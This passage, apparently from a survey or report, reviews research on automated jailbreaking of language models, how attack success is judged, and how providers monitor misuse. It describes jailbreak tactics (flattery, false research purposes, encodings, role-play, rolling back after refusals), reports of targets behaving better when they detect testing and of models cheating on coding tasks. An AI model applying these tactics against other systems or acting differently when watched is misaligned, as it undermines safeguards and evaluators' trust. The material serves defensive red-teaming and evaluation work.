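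If the bot has the relevant ability, the agent begins with direct requests that look harmless. It moves on to disguised requests only after a refusal, and to open jailbreak attempts only if those fail too. Once it has confirmed one weakness of a given type, it stops looking for more of that type. The final report includes the total number of exchanges so that a developer can see the resources each test used.

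These rules suit a developer who wants a list of things to fix. They are less suitable for estimating how vulnerable the bot is, because a search that stops at the first success can't show how many other prompts would work. The early check also depends on the bot describing its own abilities accurately.

Some weaknesses are easy to confirm. To test whether a bot will fetch a forbidden web page, the agent points it to a page containing a secret code and counts a success only if the code appears in the reply. Most harmful text can't be checked this way, so the search depends on the judge's verdict.

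### Auditing a model over many turns

Anthropic built Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, to look for a wider range of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

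A tester gives Petri a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the model being tested calls. After a multi-turn conversation, a judge model scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170 seeds, and the tester can add others.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier turn. This helps after a refusal, which may make the target more cautious if it stays in the conversation. Attackers can do the same on many chat services, which let users edit an earlier message or start again.

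A target model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to prevent this, along with 70 new scenarios, but the problem is far from solved. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often Petri's transcripts could pass for real use of a coding assistant. The score was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything and 32.8% when it had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The score's name, "realism win rate", suggests that it comes from comparing pairs of transcripts, in which case 50% would mean that the two kinds were indistinguishable.

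The extra realism did not significantly change how often the targets cheated on their coding tasks, which was the behaviour these audits tested for. That is mildly reassuring, but it may not carry over to jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak in an audit is informative even if the scene is unconvincing, because an attacker could send the same messages. A refusal in an unconvincing scene is less informative, because the target might have answered a more believable version.

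### Reasoning models as attackers

Petri's auditor follows instructions from a tester who knows what to look for. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested how well a model can jailbreak targets with almost no help. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before they answer, a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion. For each of 70 harmful requests, each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

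The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew at least one reply with the top score. Each request was tested on 36 pairs of attacker and target models, which produced up to 360 replies in total. The share of individual replies with the top score was far lower, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

As the attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B often told the target its strategy, and sometimes it stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

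The targets differed even more. The share of requests for which at least one attacker got a top-scoring reply was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61% for GPT-4o, 34% for o4-mini and 3% (two of 70) for Claude 4 Sonnet. Attackers therefore do almost as well as the overall figure suggests if they can choose the target, but they usually fail if they need an answer from the most resistant model.

Two control tests suggest that the conversations led to the top-scoring replies. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, played the attacker for ten of the requests, only four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack requires the ability to reason. A test of one weaker attacker on ten requests is limited evidence for that, especially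 since Qwen3 235B can reason and also did poorly.

The attackers mostly used tactics suggested in their instructions. They used flattery or friendly small talk in 85% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue on the grounds that a jailbreak had taken place. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Developers who use such models for red teaming will need a separate rule for when to stop, and should expect many variations on a few familiar approaches.

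The researchers also tried a simple defence against DeepSeek-R1, again on ten requests. They added the same reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had asked for something harmful. Only five of 900 replies then reached the top score. The researchers did not test how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

The target models date from 2025 and earlier, and several were already a generation behind when the journal published the study. The preprint (2025) lists GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B among them, for example. The study shows that persuasion by a model was effective and took few resources at the time, but it provides little evidence about the newest safeguards.

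### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI sent the same 1,000 random and 500 expert-made attacks to four newer models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The attacks combined techniques such as role-play, false authority, encodings and invented earlier turns in the conversation. Every attack was fixed in advance, so the search did not adapt to the models' replies.

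The harmful requests covered five fields, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose content was harmful whatever the reason for asking, and half openly stated a harmful aim. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

Testing every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept it for that field if it worked on at least four. Attacks that then worked on at least half of another 24 requests were tested on all 72 in that field. If the grading is correct, an attack that works 75% of the time passes the first stage about 97% of the time, so this stage saves a lot of money and loses few effective attacks.

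| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-made (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend much on who chose the attacks. Across the ten combinations of field and model for Grok and Gemini, the expert tended to do best where random search did best (rank correlation 0.93). Random search therefore seems good at ranking models and finding their weak subjects, even though it greatly underestimates how many attacks work.

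Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Ten expert-made attacks were universal for biology in Grok 4.3 and none were in Grok 4.5, but in the other fields Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3 or more.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People checked 600 graded replies, most of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes but rarely marked a failure as a success. If the graders miss successes evenly, an attack has to work on about 98% of the requests to reach a measured 75%.

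The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical bound for an attacker who uses the same tools and picks attacks at random. It is the same for both models in every field, so it doesn't show which model is more secure. An attacker who adapts to the models' replies might pay less. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they need a separate search against each target, but it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

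Adaptive attackers would probably find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies reported that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading system it tested, though this took increasing effort. Expert red-teamers also broke one of Anthropic's two-stage classifier systems after participants in a reward programme had failed to do so.

FAR.AI uses the test to define a minimum standard, under which no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably get a model to give practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer can meet this standard with methods that others already use and have described publicly, such as separate filters for prompts and replies and classifiers that read activations. They say that passing doesn't make a model secure. Failing is more informative because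 it shows that a model lacks protection its competitors have. This gap matters beyond that model because an attacker refused by one company can go to another.

### How to measure a search

Searches differ so much that a count of jailbreaks alone means little. One common measure is the number of flaws per thousand queries, which earlier sections used for Anthropic's safeguards. This differs from the rate per attack, because one attack can take many queries. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 per thousand attacks, but it tried each attack with 40 different requests in the first stage alone. A thousand attacks therefore took at least 40,000 queries, so the rate was at most 1.6 per thousand queries. Human red-teamers also send many queries just to learn how a system reacts, which lowers their rate without making the system safer.

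Another measure is the time to the first success. It is easy to understand and reflects what an attacker cares about, but it depends on the searchers' skill and tools. Money or total queries is a better measure than hours for agents, because thousands of copies can run at once. A search that finds nothing still gives a lower bound on the average time to a success. If successes come at a constant average rate and 300 hours pass without one, a tester can be 95% confident that the average is at least 100 hours for people of similar skill.

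Variety matters because one repair may stop a hundred similar jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues calculate an effective number of distinct finds:

*N* = (Σ *w_i*)² / Σ Σ *w_i* *w_j* *ρ_ij*

Here *w_i* is the weight of jailbreak *i*, which is higher the more reliably it works. The overlap *ρ_ij* is the number of techniques that jailbreaks *i* and *j* share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding any that all the attacks have in common. For ten equally reliable jailbreaks, *N* is 10 if none of them overlap and 1 if they are all the same. If each pair has an overlap of one half, *N* is only 1.8, so the ten jailbreaks amount to fewer than two separate weaknesses.

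The researchers use this number to correct their more detailed cost estimates, because a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is easier to break than one with ten versions of a single weakness. In these estimates, an initial eight-request screen reduced the typical cost of finding a universal jailbreak in a given field from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

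When a search finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. The best way to tell is to run the same search on a system with known flaws. The leaderboard effectively does this, because hundreds of the 1,500 attacks that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Grok and Gemini. This is evidence that Fable 5 and Sol resist this kind of attack, but only weak evidence that they resist untested attacks, such as those that change in response to a refusal.

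### Retraining detectors on new attacks

A developer can respond to a jailbreak that an agent finds by retraining the model, but that is slow and expensive. Retraining a small screening detector is much quicker. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They used six known attack methods, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers, and gave the defence one successful example of each.

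One example is not enough to train on, so they had a language model summarize the strategy behind it and write similar attacks for other harmful requests, producing 1,000 attempts per method. They trained Llama Guard 2 on these attempts mixed with harmless prompts, then set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless prompts as before.

The attack success rate, averaged over three target models, fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a cipher that the detector had not seen. Much of the drop came from the generated examples. Across new and altered attacks together, about 12% succeeded when the detector trained only on copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the same kinds of attack but much worse on the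 altered ones.

Variety is more valuable than quantity in a search for jailbreaks. A model can write close variations of a known jailbreak, so the developer mainly needs one example of each new technique.

The altered attacks were fixed in advance, and no attacker tried to get around the retrained detector. Peng and colleagues also point out that the approach works only if the developer notices new jailbreaks soon enough. The approach is a reasonable defence against an attacker who needs many answers over a long period, but a poor one when a single answer could do great damage.

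Detectors also need retraining because they go out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. The table gives average miss rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

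| Training | Attempts missed |
|---|---:|
| First month only | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with labels from people | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.3% |

Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most of the following week's versions. It also needs enough labelled data to start with. With only one week of labelled data, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while one retrained on human labels missed 0.2%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly raised the self-trained detector's miss rate to 4.4%.

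The data probably make the task look too easy. About 3,000 of the attempts came from 76 prompts on a website for sharing jailbreaks. The researchers sampled these prompts at random, weighted by users' votes, and paired them with different harmful requests, so the detector received the same text repeatedly. All the attempts were single messages.

Self-training is weak against completely new kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that add machine-generated text to a prompt, the detector caught only 10% of the successful attempts from one and 14% from the other. Each missed attempt would also enter the next round of training labeled "harmless", which could make the detector worse at recognizing that attack.

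A second check for such attacks ignores the wording and tests what a prompt does. For each prompt that has already drawn a harmful reply, a model replaces the harmful request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. This check caught 51% and 79% of the successful new attacks. On the ordinary 2023 data, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, making it less accurate than the retrained detector. It is therefore better suited to finding examples for people to review and add to the training data.

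The security company F5 (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and that users regained access the next day.

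Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that sends suspicious requests about vulnerabilities to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of tests but also catches some legitimate coding requests, as F5 notes. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its clean result for cyberattacks applies to the model with this fix already in place. The Amazon technique was also too narrow to count as universal, and a model can have many such narrow weaknesses without losing its place on the leaderboard.

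## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A detector's flag shows only that someone seems to be trying to get around the safeguards. Learning whether the attempt worked requires reading the reply. People judge replies most reliably, but a large test can produce hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers leave most of the reading to automated judges.

### Empty agreement and disguised compliance

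The opening of a reply is a poor guide to the rest. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated harmful questions into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had printed the start of a reply that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tested the attack, the full replies were mostly vague or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

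A reply can also appear to refuse but still comply. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the current version of the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Franco (2026) read a small sample of replies that five judge models had all rated as harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content.

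*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into refusals, irrelevant replies, unhelpfully vague replies, incorrect replies and successes. Irrelevant replies arise partly because disguising a request can change its meaning. A question about stealing sensitive information may turn into one about ordinary theft, and the model then gives a harmful answer that doesn't address the original request.

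Researchers disagree about which of these categories should count as a success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete answer to the original question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts any reply that at least partly complies, even if its instructions would not work. The looser standard makes sense for testing whether safety training holds, because that training is supposed to remove the model's willingness to help, but it overstates how much help an attacker would get.

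Suppose that 100 attempts produce the replies below, and that three judges each apply a different rule without error. The counts are invented.

| Reply | Number | Counts if it has no refusal phrase | Counts if at least partial | Counts only if complete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain refusal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal phrase, then a complete answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with no useful content | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
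| Partial answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Complete answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | | 55% | 35% | 15% |

The first rule gives the highest rate and still misses a third of the complete answers.

### Refusal phrases and trained classifiers

Early studies searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted replies without one as successes. The search takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared this method with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. The published error rates imply that 38 of the replies were real successes. The phrase search would have counted 66 successes, 33 of them false, while GPT-4 with a scoring instruction would have counted 36, three of them false. Both methods would have missed five real successes.

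The error can be much larger when the disguise confuses the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues on the small model Vicuna-7B, phrase matching put the success rate of CodeChameleon, the attack that uses encrypted text, at 94%, while human reviewers put it at 2%. Weak models struggle to decode the text and often produce something useless without refusing.

Some researchers reuse moderation services or guard models as judges. These tools are designed to detect harmful text, which is a different task from judging whether an attack succeeded. An insulting reply may not help an attacker, and a dangerous answer can be calm and technical. Across the attacks and models that Liu and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 11% as judged by humans, 2% by OpenAI's moderation service and 39% by Llama Guard. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) rejected the guard model WildGuard as a judge because it flagged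 replies that merely restated a harmful topic.

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, includes a classifier trained to judge whether a reply is an example of a forbidden behaviour, given a description of that behaviour. It works better than a general harm detector, but it too gave a 36% success rate on the replies from Liu and colleagues.

### Asking a general model for a score

A general model can judge replies without special training when given the request, the reply and a scoring instruction. Liu and colleagues tested one widely used GPT-4 instruction on 200 harmful requests, five attacks and four target models. GPT-4's scores gave an average success rate of 39%, compared with 11% from a majority vote of five graduate students. They report an average overestimate of 27 percentage points.

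Another instruction, borrowed from the PAIR attack, gave an average of 15%. This is much closer, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the average. For CodeChameleon on Llama 2, for example, this judge reported 2% and the students 9.5%.

Liu and colleagues improved their own judge by giving it a reference for each request, with keywords and the main information a complete answer would contain. The judge only has to compare the reply with the reference. On average, it judged 10% of attempts successful with the references and 18.5% without them. The study compares these success rates, not verdicts on individual replies, so some false successes and missed successes may have cancelled out. Testers also have to store the references safely because they contain harmful information.

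### Rubrics that divide up the decision

StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, separates willingness to answer from the quality of the answer. A model decides whether the reply is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0. The formula can still score empty replies too highly, because a convincing reply with no specific content would get 0.5. A reply that opens with a refusal and then complies would score 0 if the grading model marked it as a refusal because of its opening.

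Souly and colleagues compared nine evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and a GPT-4 judge scored them 0.21 too high. OpenAI's moderation service scored them 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were both about 0.01 too high.

Earlier research blamed many empty replies on the jailbreaks themselves, which seemed to make models less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that newer models don't show this loss when tested with the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. If that holds generally, a judge can't assume that a heavily disguised request produces a useless answer.

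JADES, from 2025, divides the request itself. It breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply that address each one, and scores each answer:

score = Σ *w_i* · *s_i*

Suppose three sub-questions have weights *w_i* of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a reply half answers the first, ignores the second and fully answers the third, its score is 0.25 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.45. JADES counts this as a partial success because the score is above 0.25 but below 0.75, where full success begins. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) tests an extended version that checks the reply's claims against Wikipedia before scoring, which could catch confident but false instructions.

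JailMeter first removes material that has nothing to do with the question, such as the story or program code that a disguise produces. One agent splits the reply into pieces and another selects the relevant ones. Two more agents rate the selection for relevance, *s*_rel, and conciseness, *s*_con, which gives

quality = *s*_rel − β · (1 − *s*_con)

The setting β controls the penalty for leaving in irrelevant text. The selecting agent revises its choice until the quality stops improving or the agent reaches a limit. A final agent then decides whether the remaining text fully answers the original question.

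Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, of which people had labelled 73 as successful. They left out obvious refusals to make the test harder. JailMeter found 69 of the 73 successes (94.52% recall) and wrongly counted five other replies as successes (93.24% precision). Its overall accuracy was 97.27%. The final agent alone reached 87.88% accuracy, so selecting the relevant text helped considerably. A smaller model trained to imitate the whole process reached 95.15%.

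Accuracy is a weak measure on data like these. A method based on Llama Guard found none of the 73 successes and was still 77.88% accurate, because most of the replies were failed jailbreaks.

### Six evaluators with one judge model

Developers usually test their evaluators on their own data with a judge model of their choice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six evaluators on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. Five used the same judge model, an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B, and the sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier. One set was JailMeter's 330 replies, and the other was 400 replies, including refusals, from JADES's developers.

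JADES did best on both sets. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies and 95.2% of the 330, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT matched them on 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third, with 88.3% on the larger set. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, did much worse. On JailMeter's set, its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

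Mu attributes the results of JADES and StrongREJECT to their structure. A judge asked for an overall verdict can give credit for an eager tone or alarming vocabulary, whereas a rubric makes it check separately for a refusal and for useful content. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. HarmBench's classifier gives one yes-or-no answer, and its results came close to StrongREJECT's. JailMeter has the most elaborate procedure of the six, yet it ranked below JADES and StrongREJECT even on its own test set.

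The judge model may matter as much as the rubric. On JailMeter's data, StrongREJECT had an F1 score of 37.5% when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, and 85.0% when Mu ran it with the Qwen model. Anyone who changes the model behind an evaluator therefore needs to retest the evaluator.

Some apparent errors also come from different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar, another of the six, counts a relevant reply as a success if it adds some content and expresses willingness to help, while JailMeter's labels require a complete answer. In tests by Huang and colleagues, JailbreakRadar found 98.6% of the replies that met the stricter standard, but only 24% of the replies it counted as successes met that standard.

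### Debates between judges

Agents can also debate whether a reply is harmful before another agent scores it. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built such a system and tested it on HAJailBench, their collection of 11,100 human-labelled replies. The system first filters out obvious refusals, then selects five aspects of safety that fit the case. A critic argues that the reply is harmful, a defender argues that it isn't, and a judge reads the debate and gives a score.

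The researchers measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

GPT-4o scored 0.759 when judging alone. The debate system scored 0.733 with the much smaller Qwen3-14B, at 46% of the cost. Llama Guard 3 scored about 0, and the best of the other guard models scored 0.351. Without a debate, the Qwen system scored 0.571. One round raised this to 0.696 and three rounds raised it to 0.733, but further rounds lowered it slightly.

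The comparison may favour GPT-4o a little. Lin and colleagues sent a reply for another human review when the first human score differed widely from that of GPT-4o or a DeepSeek judge. The reviewers did not see the models' scores, but they could correct earlier labels mainly where a model disagreed. The saving is also small in absolute terms, since judging all 11,100 replies at the study's prices would cost about $10 with GPT-4o and $4.60 with the debate system.

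### When judges share the same mistakes

Agreement between automated judges is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels for replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than a coin flip on a balanced selection of these replies. For some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected the errors.

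The result applies to the doubtful replies that remain after a first judge has removed the clear failures. It is consistent with the 92% agreement between GPT-4 and experts on an ordinary mix of replies, many of which are easy to judge.

Attacks that make many tries benefit most from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rates a share *f* of useless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in *N* useless replies is

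1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a judge wrongly marks one in a thousand failed tries as a success, and its errors are independent, 1,000 failed tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A repeated-sampling attack may make 10,000 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved repeated sampling from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction removes false successes but doesn't account for real successes the judge missed.

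Missed successes can be common too. The graders for the AI Security Leaderboard matched human judgments on 89% of replies but missed almost a quarter of the real successes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 replies, most of them difficult for the automated grader. The person counted 494 successes, while the grader counted 402. When the grader's five verdicts on a reply were split, its final verdict agreed with the person's no more often than chance. Split verdicts are an easy way to find replies that need human review.

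### Five judges for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Franco combined a lenient first judge with a strict panel. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybercrime and child safety. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Besides TAP and PAIR, the study used one method that rewrote each request once with a persuasion technique and another that applied fixed disguises such as encodings. The current version also includes the newer Fable 5.1.

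During an attack, a fast scorer guided the search and stopped it after an apparent success. The panel later reviewed every apparent success, and at least four of its five members had to confirm each one. The members were Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, each from a different developer.

The scorer flagged 6,840 attempts and the panel confirmed 3,217, or 47%. The share varied greatly between attacks and targets.

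| Attack | Target | Share of flagged attempts confirmed | Confirmed successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 333 of 4,346 | 7.7% |
| PAIR | Fable 5 | 29.6% | 177 of 3,766 | 4.7% |
| TAP | Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 667 of 7,826 | 8.5% |
| TAP | Fable 5 | 59.9% | 393 of 7,826 | 5.0% |
| TAP | Fable 5.1 | 93.8% | 685 of 7,826 | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 55.2% | 235 of 7,826 | 3.0% |
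| Persuasion | Fable 5 | 54.1% | 33 of 7,826 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion | Fable 5.1 | 71.8% | 597 of 7,826 | 7.6% |

These figures imply that PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 would have been about 49% if judged by the first scorer alone, more than six times the confirmed rate. PAIR could make up to 96 tries per request and stopped when the scorer reported a success, so the scorer had many chances to report one wrongly. Fixed disguises almost never worked, with confirmed success rates of 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5.

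Franco kept every judge's verdict, so the voting rule can be changed afterwards. The next table pools the results of TAP and persuasion, the two attacks used in full against all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least two | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
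| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and stronger if three or more are required. The sharp drop in the last row is largely due to Gemini, which confirmed 20% of the flagged attempts, while each of the other four judges confirmed between 58% and 67%. Attempts that meet the four-vote rule often have votes from every judge except Gemini.

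The success rate also depends on whether unanswered attempts are counted. Fable 5 replied to 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates: 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came mostly from returning nothing. Persuasion attempts that got a reply still succeeded far less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%). An empty reply protects the public as well as a written refusal does, so the overall rate is the better measure of risk, and the rate among answered attempts helps explain it.

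The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable than the one between the two older models because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 later, with a different attacking model that also served as the scorer for TAP. That change may explain why the panel confirmed so many of the flagged attempts on Fable 5.1.

Franco describes all the rates as lower bounds, because the panel never examined replies that the first scorer had missed. They are lower bounds only if the panel rarely counts a failure as a success, and no large human sample has tested that. The panel's 620 confirmed successes against Fable 5 are compatible with the model's clean result on the AI Security Leaderboard, because the leaderboard counted only universal jailbreaks, while Franco counted single answers on a much wider range of subjects.

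### Using the judge as the filter

A judge can't fairly measure a filter that uses the same judge. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies and the judge flags 70 of them. If the developer also uses this judge to block replies, those 70 are blocked and the other 30 reach the user. When the developer then measures attack success with the same judge, it flags none of those 30, so the measured success rate is zero however bad the judge is.

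*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) points out that many safety benchmarks use a fixed program to decide what is harmful, so a developer can filter replies with that program and get a perfect safety score. Such a filter may also block harmless text. HarmBench's classifier, for example, consistently flagged answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

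A separate judge avoids the automatic perfect score, but it may share blind spots with the filter if both were trained on the same labels or come from the same model family. *Blind, Not Weak* used different models for defence and measurement, and checked the measuring model against human labels. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared defences against bomb-making requests by grading the replies themselves instead of using automated graders. At least two of them had to agree on borderline cases.

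## What human reviewers see and what they decide

Graders in a test only have to decide whether an attack worked, but people who review live traffic also have to work out who is behind a conversation and what to do about the account. They can read only a tiny share of conversations, so automated systems add cases to their review queue.

### How a conversation reaches a reviewer

Anthropic began using self-assessment in June 2026 and described it that October. After each reply, Claude receives a hidden instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It reports the type of harm, a priority score, a one-sentence explanation and whether it refused. The user can't see this exchange, and Claude doesn't see it in later turns.

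Claude has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory, so checking it takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. A separate detector would have to process the whole conversation again. 凤凰网 reports that Claude's check adds less than 2% to the compute for running the model, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's smaller constitutional classifiers of 2025.

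A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked through the company's safety rules and wrote example assessments for training. Claude learned to imitate only the assessments, not the harmful requests and replies that came before them. It then practised in simulated conversations, where its reward depended on the format, the verdict, the category and subcategory of harm, whether it reported refusals correctly, and how close its priority score came to the stronger model's. The order of the queue therefore largely reflects the stronger model's priority scores.

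Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% and 94% figures don't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier didn't flag.

The method works much better with more capable models. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the detection rate at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, so a service that runs on a small model needs other detectors. When Anthropic left every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, detection of those harms barely fell. This suggests that Claude was applying a general understanding of harm, which should help with kinds of misuse nobody has listed yet.

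A 1% false-positive rate is still far too high for people to read every flag. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would produce 10,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 104 reviewers. Grouping flags by customer each night makes the workload manageable, because staff start with accounts that had several serious flags in one day. But a single dangerous conversation from an account with no other serious flags may have to wait.

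Grouping works well against large-scale misuse. In one investigation, self-assessment revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led staff to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust.

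### A misled model as its own reviewer
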